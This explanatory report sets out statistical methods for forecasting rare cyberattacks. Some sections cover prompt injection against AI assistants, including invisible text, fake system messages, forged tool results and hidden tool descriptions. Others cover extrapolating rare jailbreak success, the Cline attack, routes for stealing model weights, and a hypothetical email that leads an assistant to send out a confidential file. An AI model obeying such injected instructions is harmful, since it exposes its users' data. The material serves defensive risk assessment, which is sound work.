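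A forecast for next year depends on both the chance of detecting an attack, d, and how firmly the forecaster held the earlier belief. Suppose the forecaster expected 0.5 attacks a year, and this belief has the same weight as one attack in two years of perfect observation. A year with no observed attacks adds d years of observation, so the forecast falls to 1/2.1, or 0.48, when d is 10% and to 1/2.9, or 0.34, when d is 90%. If the belief instead has the weight of ten attacks in 20 years, a year with no observed attacks lowers the forecast only to 10/20.9, or 0.48, when d is 90%.

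In practice, nobody knows d, the chance of detecting an attack if one occurs, exactly. If 10% and 90% seem equally likely values for d, an estimated 30% chance of an attack falls to about 18% when none is seen. A forecaster who can find out which value is right will learn more than one who waits another year without seeing an attack.

### The chance of a kind never seen before

Defenders sometimes have plenty of recorded attacks but worry about a type that is missing from the list. The Good-Turing estimate uses the rarest types on the list to judge how much is missing. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The estimate is

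chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose a company has recorded 50 attempts at prompt injection against its AI assistant:

| Technique | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Invisible text | 20 |
| Fake system message | 12 |
| Forged tool result | 8 |
| Instructions in an image | 4 |
| Encoded text | 2 |
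| Four other techniques | 1 each |

Four techniques appear only once in the 50 attempts, so the chance that the next attempt uses a new technique is about 4/50, or 8%. This estimate comes from setting aside each attempt in turn and checking whether its technique appears among the other 49. It does for 46 of the attempts, but the remaining four use techniques that would have been new.

Many techniques can remain unseen even if the next attempt will probably use a familiar one. Chao1, a related estimate from ecology, puts the number of unseen techniques at about f₁²/(2 × f₂), where f₂ is the number of techniques seen exactly twice. Here that is 16/2 = 8, nearly as many as the nine already seen. This figure is very rough because there are so few attempts. Both estimates also depend on how the analyst sorts the attempts. For example, splitting "invisible text" into white text and tiny text could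 create new singletons.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to undiscovered software bugs. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs and runs software on each to look for crashes. Böhme treats each input like an animal that a biologist catches in a forest, and each path through the code like a species. An input that triggers an undiscovered crash also counts as a new species. The chance that the next input finds any new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it finds a new bug.

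Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes, and 447 paths had appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore 447/63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. After 24 hours it was about one in 1.3 million. The rule of three would give a much smaller upper bound on the chance of a crash, about one in 21 million after 12 hours, but it assumes the fuzzer keeps sampling inputs in the same way.

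Most modern fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and build on them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially understate the risk when applied to such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop a search that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

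Linked discoveries cause the opposite error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters an unexplored region and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of runs then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead use the share of runs that contain at least one singleton, which is 3/100. In tests on real software, the median error of their method was one-fifth that of the usual method. Similarly, if one attacker uses ten new techniques, a security team should count one surprising attacker instead of ten surprises.

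### Extrapolating from the worst results of a small test

A count of failed attacks doesn't measure how close each one came to succeeding. AI models usually give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so a jailbreak that fails on one try might work once in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast model failures that a test was too small to find.

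They first estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on one try. They then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

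highest score among n queries ≈ α + β × ln n

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten scores and extend it to a larger n. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries works once in 1,000,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros, which is proportional to −ln p, falls from six to four, so the fraction is two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 10,000 queries should work about 0.2% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. An attacker who found that last query and repeated it 100 times would have an 81% chance of at least one success. Yet a tester who tried each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no attack succeed.

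Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were. The average error across those settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more than that. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

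To save money, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The study extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, but Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a deployed model may receive billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation.

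Several papers from 2026 build on this work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates each query's risk with fewer samples, then forecasts the worst case among unseen queries. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* puts the reduction in samples at a factor of 10 to 20 and describes a method with a larger reduction. But the forecasting test in *Estimating Tail Risks* was fairly easy. It randomly split 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% for "deployment", so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so most questions must have appeared in both sets.

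*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise probabilities for individual rare events, which could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that a small test forecasts their worst failures more accurately. Scale is also a problem for other kinds of testing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment are less informative about rarer behaviours.

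### An opponent who adapts

All these methods assume that future attempts will resemble past ones, and attackers have a reason to make them different. For example, earlier attacks had failed against the published defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke, but those attacks were not designed for the defences they targeted. The rule of three would have turned these failures into a low upper bound on the chance of a successful attack, and more failures of the same kind would have lowered it further. Laplace's rule would also have given a misleadingly low estimate.

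When no attack has been seen, the detection probability is the least reliable part of the estimate. Suppose a company's tools catch 90% of malicious emails but only 5% of malicious messages in group chats. Attackers who learn this will move to group chats. If an analyst still uses 90% after they move, a year with no detections would lower the estimated chance of an attack from 30% to 4%, when the correct figure is 29%. Better detection on one channel can therefore reduce the number of attacks observed without making the company safer.

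Good-Turing can fail when attackers choose a technique because defenders have never seen it. In the example with 50 attempts, the 8% estimate applies to the next attempt by the usual attackers. A skilled group that has seen the company block all nine known techniques will almost certainly try a tenth.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of many queries drawn from the same source, and tested their method only on attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who uses each answer to improve the next query can find one as bad as the worst in a billion after far fewer attempts, or find a kind of query that the source would never produce. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic as it changes. That would reveal a gradual shift, but perhaps not a jailbreak developed on another account and used only once.

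Testers can reduce these problems by adapting too. If skilled people who know how the current version works attack it with the latest automated tools and no attack succeeds, that result is more relevant than the same result from a longer campaign without these advantages. When someone publishes a new technique, earlier testing hours should no longer count towards the bound for attackers who use it.

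The unadjusted methods remain reasonable for attackers who reuse known attacks. Pasting a known jailbreak into a chatbot, or planting a familiar prompt injection on a web page, is much like the random trials in the formulas. Many criminals work this way as long as it is profitable, so a long run of failures is good evidence about their future attempts until one of them obtains a better tool.

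## Base rates from older computer security

When nobody has seen an attack, an estimate of its likelihood depends heavily on the prior. The history of ordinary software is an obvious source for that prior, because researchers have catalogued hundreds of thousands of flaws and recorded attacks on some of them.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

The main catalogue of security flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each published flaw an identifier. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a study that found recorded exploitation for 5% of flaws. It also reports that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,228 entries in December 2024, or about 0.5% of the 260,000 CVEs.

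CISA's figure is lower partly because the agency lists a flaw only if it matters to the US government or critical infrastructure and has a fix or workaround. Both figures leave out exploitation that nobody noticed.

Neither figure helps a company decide which flaws to fix. Mell and Spring report that companies fix about 16% of their flaws each month. If a company has 1,000 open flaws and attackers will exploit 50 of them, fixing 160 at random would remove, on average, only eight of those 50.

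Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from a patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. These averages cover only the flaws that attackers exploited. If attackers exploit 5% of flaws, and half of those within five days, a new flaw has a 2.5% chance of being exploited in that time.

### From monthly scores to yearly chances

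The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) helps companies choose which vulnerabilities to fix first. Every day, it estimates the chance that someone will observe attackers exploiting each CVE in the next 30 days. The fourth version dates from March 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits*.

EPSS is a machine-learning model with several thousand inputs. Its developers train it on data from a few companies that monitor customers' networks for attacks. They exclude information about whether attackers have already exploited a flaw, because including it made the model worse at predicting new exploitation.

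A small monthly chance can become a large yearly one. If the periods are independent, the chances combine in the same way as repeated attempts at an attack, as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance per period | Periods in a year | Chance over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a day | 365 | 31% |
| 1% a month | 12 | 11% |
| 5% a month | 12 | 46% |
| 10% a month | 12 | 72% |

Mell and Spring's metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), applies the same arithmetic to a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. One of their examples is a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for the website software WordPress. Over 20 periods, its score was usually about 5% and never rose above 16%. The combined probability is 70%, whereas adding the scores would give an impossible 115%.

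LEV gives most flaws a very low probability of having been exploited, but there are so many of them that attackers will have exploited a good number. If 200,000 flaws each have a 1% chance, the expected number exploited is 2,000, and LEV can't identify which ones. Mell and Spring therefore recommend using LEV alongside lists of known exploited flaws. They also found several hundred flaws with a probability close to 100%, many of them missing from the lists they tested.

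*Introduction to LEV*, a guide for security teams, objects that attacks in different periods are not independent. Suppose 5% of a group of flaws are attacked every month and the other 95% never are. An analyst who can't tell them apart would correctly give each flaw a 5% chance of attack in any month, but the chance over a year would also be 5%, not the 46% in the table.

The guide also criticises a second version of the metric, which divides each 30-day score by 30 to get a daily chance. For a score of 90%, this gives 3% a day, which compounds to only 60% over 30 days. The correct daily figure is 7.4%. The error is negligible for low scores but large for the high scores that security teams care about most.

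Mell and Spring acknowledge that they lacked the data to measure LEV's accuracy. A similar score for prompt injection would need private logs from email, chat and agent services.

### Techniques that spread and techniques that did not

EPSS scores individual flaws. Whether criminals will adopt a whole new technique is a different question, and four well-known techniques had very different outcomes.

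SQL injection exploits websites that build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. An attacker types text that changes the command, for example to make the database return every customer's record. The hacker magazine *Phrack* described the method in 1998. A decade later, criminals used it to help steal more than 130 million card numbers from the payment processor Heartland and other companies.

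Forging a digital certificate, which identifies the source of a website or program, took more skill. The issuer uses a hash function to compute a short summary of the certificate, then signs that summary. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same summary, the signature on one also works for the other. In 2004, researchers published pairs of inputs that had the same summary under the hash function MD5, and in 2008 a team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that browsers would trust. In 2012, analysts discovered Flame, a spying program that used a forged certificate to pass as a Microsoft update. Its makers had developed their own variant of the MD5 attack.

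Rowhammer and Spectre are famous attacks, but neither has a well-documented use in crime or espionage. In Rowhammer, which researchers published in 2014, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. Spectre, published in 2018, exploits the way processors run instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed. This leaves tiny timing differences that an attacker can use to work out secrets. Working Spectre exploits appeared on a malware-scanning site in 2021, but they seem to have come from a commercial tool for authorised testing.

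| Technique | Reliability | Reward | Easier route | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | High on a vulnerable site | A whole customer database | Rarely anything cheaper | Odd requests in web logs |
| Forged certificate | High, after a difficult calculation | Trusted access to chosen computers | Stealing a real signing key | The forged certificate itself |
| Rowhammer | Varies with the memory chip | More control over a computer already running the attacker's code | An ordinary software flaw | Resembles a hardware fault |
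| Spectre | Varies with processor and software | Fragments of memory, often slowly | Phishing or password-stealing software | Almost none |

Attackers have little use for Spectre when they can get in by easier methods, which probably explains much of the difference. Even well-resourced attackers use old methods when these still work, as the model of the work-averse attacker predicts. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a joint advisory with CISA and allied agencies, lists eight flaws, dating from 2014 to 2023, that state-linked hackers exploited. The hackers also tried common passwords on many accounts.

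The makers of Flame committed much greater resources because a trusted Microsoft update could get them into computers that ordinary methods might not reach. A difficult technique can therefore appeal to a spy agency long before it appeals to any criminal.

SQL injection leaves evidence in logs that many companies keep, so it appears often in the record partly because it is easy to detect. A spy who used Spectre might leave no trace. The lack of recorded Spectre attacks is therefore good evidence against widespread criminal use but weak evidence against a few uses by intelligence agencies.

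### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found the bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because exploitation seemed impossible. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits.

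Many people expected mass break-ins, and attempts started at once. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successes. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, found dozens of experts who agreed that no attempt had worked. The security company Sophos had reported a success and then retracted the report.

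GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports activity on the company's own sensors, some of them deliberately vulnerable. By 28 October the sensors had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from one internet address. That is about one success per 105,000 attempts. The rate is weak evidence of how often a competent attacker would succeed, because many people were running code that could never have worked on a real site.

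In *I want my Wednesday back*, the freelance developer Luitjes (2026) explains why the exploit was unreliable. A web server has many PHP processes, and the attacker must get four requests in a row to the same one. The best public exploit he found managed this by keeping 149 of a test server's 150 processes busy. On a real site, the attacker would not know the number of processes or the exact version of PHP. Trying 1,000 possible process counts for each of 50 common versions would take 50,000 attempts, or almost six days at ten seconds each. The flood of connections would probably alert the site's owner long before then.

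A skilled group did much better by choosing a more predictable target. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributed to Chinese hackers. The hackers found about 19,000 internet-connected firewalls of one type and selected 240 in four countries that ran versions suited to their exploit. They then combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to gain full control. Dream found 24 compromised firewalls, equal to 10% of the target list. The hackers left a way back into 22 and concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

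Other attacks reportedly succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes the theft of password data from a European government body and signs that the attackers used AI agents. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported at the end of October that attackers had not compromised any WordPress sites, although the flaws potentially affected more than 22.6 million exposed systems.

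The time from disclosure to attack depends on which event counts as the attack:

| Event | Date in October 2026 | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt seen by Amazon | 17 | −4 |
| Most of the firewall break-ins found by Dream | 23–24 | 2 to 3 |
| First success on GreyNoise's sensors | 28 | 7 |

The feared wave of website break-ins is missing from the table because nobody had reported one by the end of October. The danger had not fully passed, since Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related new flaw on 23 November. But by 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

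Forecasters would have been right to expect someone to exploit these flaws within a week, but wrong to expect criminals to take over a million websites in that time. The reason the mass takeover did not happen is less clear. Whittaker credits both the difficulty of the exploit and the months of secret work that got fixes to large web hosts before the public release. If early patching was the main reason, the same precautions might work again, but if difficulty was, an equally widespread flaw that is easy to exploit could still cause the disaster people feared.

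### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Prompt injection is often compared to SQL injection, because in both cases a system treats an outsider's text as an instruction. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* covered an early warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025, the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argues in detail against the comparison.

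SQL injection can be prevented with parameterised queries. The programmer gives the database a fixed command with gaps in it, and the database treats whatever fills the gaps as data, so it never runs a command that a visitor types there.

A language model has no such gaps, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, or mark the stranger's words as untrusted, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow the stranger's instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

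He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Since developers can't stop the model from becoming confused, they should limit what it can do. He favors a rule under which a model reading someone's text has only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open confidential files, whatever instructions the email contained.

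David C's argument undermines the comparison with SQL injection more for the later decline in attacks than for the early years. SQL injection is now rare on websites, and forecasters have no good reason to expect prompt injection to decline in the same way. But the fix for SQL injection made little difference in the early years. Attacks peaked around 2010, when, David C notes, few of the websites using SQL had dealt with the risk. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

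The timing is also uncertain. About 12 years passed between the *Phrack* article and the peak. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, so the same interval would put its peak around 2034. But attacks on databases couldn't become common until websites started using databases, and companies may be adding AI to existing products much faster than websites adopted databases.

### One attack, two comparison groups

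Any attack belongs to many groups with different base rates, and the data do not show which group is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. For example, researchers demonstrated in 2025 that attackers could hide instructions in the description of an AI agent's tool, but this method had no recorded criminal use by July 2026. An estimate of the chance that attackers will ever use it depends on which group supplies the base rate.

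One defensible comparison group is all published software flaws, which gives a base rate of 5%. Its advantage is that it includes thousands of failures, but most entries are bugs in a single product.

Another group consists of techniques that make a system treat data as instructions. David C mentions SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows. Cross-site scripting plants code in a web page for other visitors' browsers to run, and buffer overflows put too much data into a program's memory so that some of it can run as code. Attackers have used all three heavily, so Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. This group is closer in mechanism, but its techniques are famous largely because attackers used them. Adding Rowhammer and Spectre as two failures lowers the estimate to (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%.

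A forecast for the next year also needs an assumption about timing. The last two columns give the constant yearly chance that would produce the "ever" figure over 12 years (the time SQL injection took to peak) or over two years.

| Comparison group | Ever | Next year, if spread over 12 years | Next year, if spread over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published flaws | 5% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Three injection techniques, Rowhammer and Spectre | 57% | 7% | 35% |
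| Three injection techniques | 80% | 13% | 55% |

The answers for next year range from 0.4% to 55%, a more than hundredfold difference, and every step towards them is defensible.

Part of the gap comes from comparing a flaw in one product with a technique that could work on many. If 20 products each had one such flaw, and each flaw had an independent 5% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one would be 64%. With CISA's 0.5%, it would be 9.5%. Forecasters should therefore decide whether they are estimating the risk to one named product or to any product before they choose a group.

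The features that separated SQL injection from Rowhammer can narrow the range further. Like SQL injection, hidden tool descriptions are easy to write and could expose valuable data. But an attacker who can get someone to install a malicious tool can often put ordinary malicious code in it instead, as one did in 2025. That easier route is a good reason to choose an estimate well below 55%, though it doesn't give an exact number.

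### Why older time lags are too long

Historical delays partly measure how long people took to write exploits. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that attackers have had plenty of vulnerable targets but too little skilled labour. They cite research from 2017 in which people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

AI agents can now do much of the work of writing an exploit. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three agent systems 209 published memory flaws, along with crash diagnostics. The weakest system triggered 161 and the strongest triggered 201, or 96%. Triggering a flaw in a test is easier than taking over a real computer, and the researchers did not measure how soon criminals would attack. Still, the result makes it hard to defend a forecast that allows three weeks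 for writing an exploit.

When exploits take less time to write, defenders can lose their whole margin of safety. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. A company that updates on day 14 has a week to spare if writing an exploit takes 21 days, but is exposed for 13 days if it takes one.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit may change too, but the direction is less clear. The PHP bugs seemed unexploitable until researchers had help from AI, so other flaws that people once dismissed could become dangerous. AI is also finding more flaws, many of which may never interest an attacker. If the number of flaws published each year rose from 40,000 to 120,000 while the exploited share fell from 5% to 3%, the number exploited would still rise from 2,000 to 3,600.

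Even with faster exploit writing, attackers still have to find suitable targets and make money from them, and the public PHP exploits remained unreliable on busy websites. Past delays are most misleading where technical work caused most of the wait, as it did for many software flaws. Faster exploit writing makes less difference to many prompt injections, which need almost no technical work because the published text is itself the attack.

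## Expert judgement, forecasts and risk models

Estimates based on the history of ordinary software put the chance that attackers would adopt one new technique next year at 0.4% to 55%, depending on the comparison group. Choosing a figure within such a range usually means asking experts, and their answers depend a good deal on how the organiser asks.

### How structured elicitation works

When security specialists discuss an attack as a group, their estimates tend to drift towards those of whoever speaks first or sounds most certain. Structured elicitation guards against this by having each expert write down an estimate, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's. The experts then compare answers, argue about the differences and privately give a second estimate, which doesn't have to match the others. The discussion helps by bringing out facts that only one expert knew and cases where experts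 read the question differently.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. An expert might answer "2% to 20%, most likely 8%, and I'm 70% sure". Letting experts choose their own limits and then say how confident they are in them reduces systematic errors in that confidence.

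The organiser then has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of an attack at 2%, 10% and 30%. The average is 14%, but the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one high answer, is 8.4%. The organiser can also give more weight to experts who have been accurate before. In a method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, the weights depend on how well the experts answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows. If the three experts received weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the combined estimate would be 7.2%.

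Weighting experts by past accuracy works poorly for rare attacks. For example, one expert might give each of 20 possible attacks a 1% chance, and another might give each a 5% chance. The chance that none happens is 82% if the first expert is right and 36% if the second is, so seeing no attacks would be only weak evidence that the first expert is more accurate. The organiser can test experts on more common events, but skill at forecasting those may not carry over to rare attacks.

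### RAND's ratings of ways to steal a model

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND asked experts which attackers could steal the weights (the numbers learned in training) of a leading AI model. RAND could not answer this from public cases, because it knew of only one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked. National security experts also said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

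RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 routes of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It then scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for five levels of attacker. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, later adopted the same levels and used a small survey to estimate how many attackers belong to each:

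| Level | Typical operation | Budget | Example | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | About 1 million |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100 to 1,000 |
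| 4 | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | US, China, Russia | About 5 |

Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. It accounts for whether the weakness is likely to exist, whether the attacker could exploit it and whether they would be willing to. RAND did not tie the scores to percentages, so a 3 has no exact meaning. Because each score covers only one operation, a low score can still matter if many groups try.

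RAND's process was looser than the IDEA protocol. RAND showed experts its tentative scores and asked for corrections, which may have anchored them, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The final score was a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when real cases showed otherwise.

Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, spies and the abilities of states, where little evidence is public. Most experts agreed that nobody could be very sure about five attack routes specific to AI, such as using a model's answers to copy it. A single score does not show whether experts all said "perhaps" or were split between "easy" and "impossible".

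Attackers have since used some of the AI routes. Anthropic reported in 2026 that fraudulent accounts had been used to copy a model's abilities on a large scale, through 16 million exchanges. In the attack on the coding tool Cline, the attacker used prompt injection to run software of their choice. This resembles another route on RAND's list, although the attacker took release credentials rather than model weights. These cases support RAND's decision to include routes with little public history. They don't test the scores, because RAND didn't predict when attacks would happen or how many there would be.

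RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the method to trade secrets about how to build AI. It identifies 44 routes of attack and points out that some secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. There may never be a good public record of such thefts, so expert judgement will probably remain the main evidence.

### Joining estimates in a network

A forecaster can break an attack into steps and ask experts how likely each one is to succeed. Suppose an attacker emails a company's AI assistant instructions to send out a confidential file. If the email has an 80% chance of reaching the assistant, the assistant then has a 5% chance of obeying, and the file then has a 50% chance of getting past the company's controls, the attack has a 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2% chance of succeeding.

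Each figure has to assume that the previous step worked. A company whose assistant follows instructions from strangers may well have weak controls elsewhere, so the 50% should apply to such companies, not to companies in general. If the attacker also has an independent second route with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one route works is 0.02 + 0.03 − (0.02 × 0.03), or 4.94%. A diagram of such steps, with arrows showing which probabilities depend on others, is called a Bayesian network.

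Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, built nine Bayesian networks for crimes such as ransomware and phishing. Each network includes the three factors of the basic formula (attackers, attempts and success rate), plus the damage from a successful attack. They studied criminals who use AI against other targets, so only the method carries over to attacks on AI systems. Yuan and Murphy (2026) also use Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, with phishing as their case study.

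SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert judged up to ten factors in a single ransomware scenario at five levels of AI ability, then judged them again after a discussion. A simulation combined the answers by drawing values at random thousands of times. Each draw took every factor from the same expert, so that an expert's pessimism across all the factors carried through the calculation. All nine experts had equal weight.

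The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance that a step would succeed, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Careful work on success rates may therefore do little to narrow the final answer. Some experts were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between an answer's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38, varying from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI help as its starting value without it, possibly because the expert had overlooked that value.

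Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five invented experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which could give a false impression of certainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

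Data can replace some expert guesses. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and detailed records of past breaches. They asked experts to estimate only the relative cost of each phase of known attacks, which is probably easier to judge than the number of crimes per year.

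The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of expert. Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, about computer worms that destroy data. They asked about a world with no further progress in AI, and about one in which freely available AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful kind of exploit within three months. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents.

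| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion of damage, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| Same chance, with the stronger AI | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from the first such worm, no further AI progress | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |

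The damage figures in the last two rows differ by factors of about six and ten, although they should be fairly close because the largest worms probably do most of the harm. Halstead and Righetti calculated the first of these rows from the stated chances of a $10 billion worm and the second from the respondents' forecasts for different sizes of total damage. They found the larger figures implausible, since past worms suggest an average of about $1 billion a year. A forecaster who used only one form of the question would not have noticed the problem.

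A formula can also make guesses look more precise than they are. The astronomer Frank Drake estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of mostly unknown factors. Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) adapted this method to successful attacks on a model in *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*. Their version has seven factors, including the model's popularity, its size and how long outsiders have been able to query it. They call the equation a heuristic and the inputs best guesses.

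The equation gives a figure of 14.4 for the language model T5 and 5.8 for GPT-3. But it uses the number of authors on each model's paper as the measure of the size of the organisation behind it, so doubling the number of authors would double the "attacks". Better training data also raises the figure. The equation is useful as a list of things to consider, but its output shouldn't be read as a count of attacks.

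### How past forecasts turned out

Gartner's e-book *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020) contains a much-repeated forecast that through 2022, 30% of all "AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples against AI-powered systems. The e-book covers the same trends that Gartner (2019) presented at a conference in October 2019.

The e-book doesn't define an AI cyberattack. If the term covers only attacks on AI systems, 30% could be about right, with attacks that use stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws making up the rest. If it also covers crimes committed with AI, such as the e-book's example of a machine-written phishing email, the true share was probably much lower. Nobody counted either total, so the forecast can't be scored.

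Other writers changed the forecast as they repeated it. *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021) gave the figure as 30% of all cyberattacks, a far stronger claim that was almost certainly wrong. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* dropped the 2022 deadline. The same article cites a Gartner survey in which 41% of organisations reported an AI security incident, and 27% of those incidents were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. The survey doesn't separate poisoning, theft and adversarial examples from other attacks, so it can't confirm the forecast.

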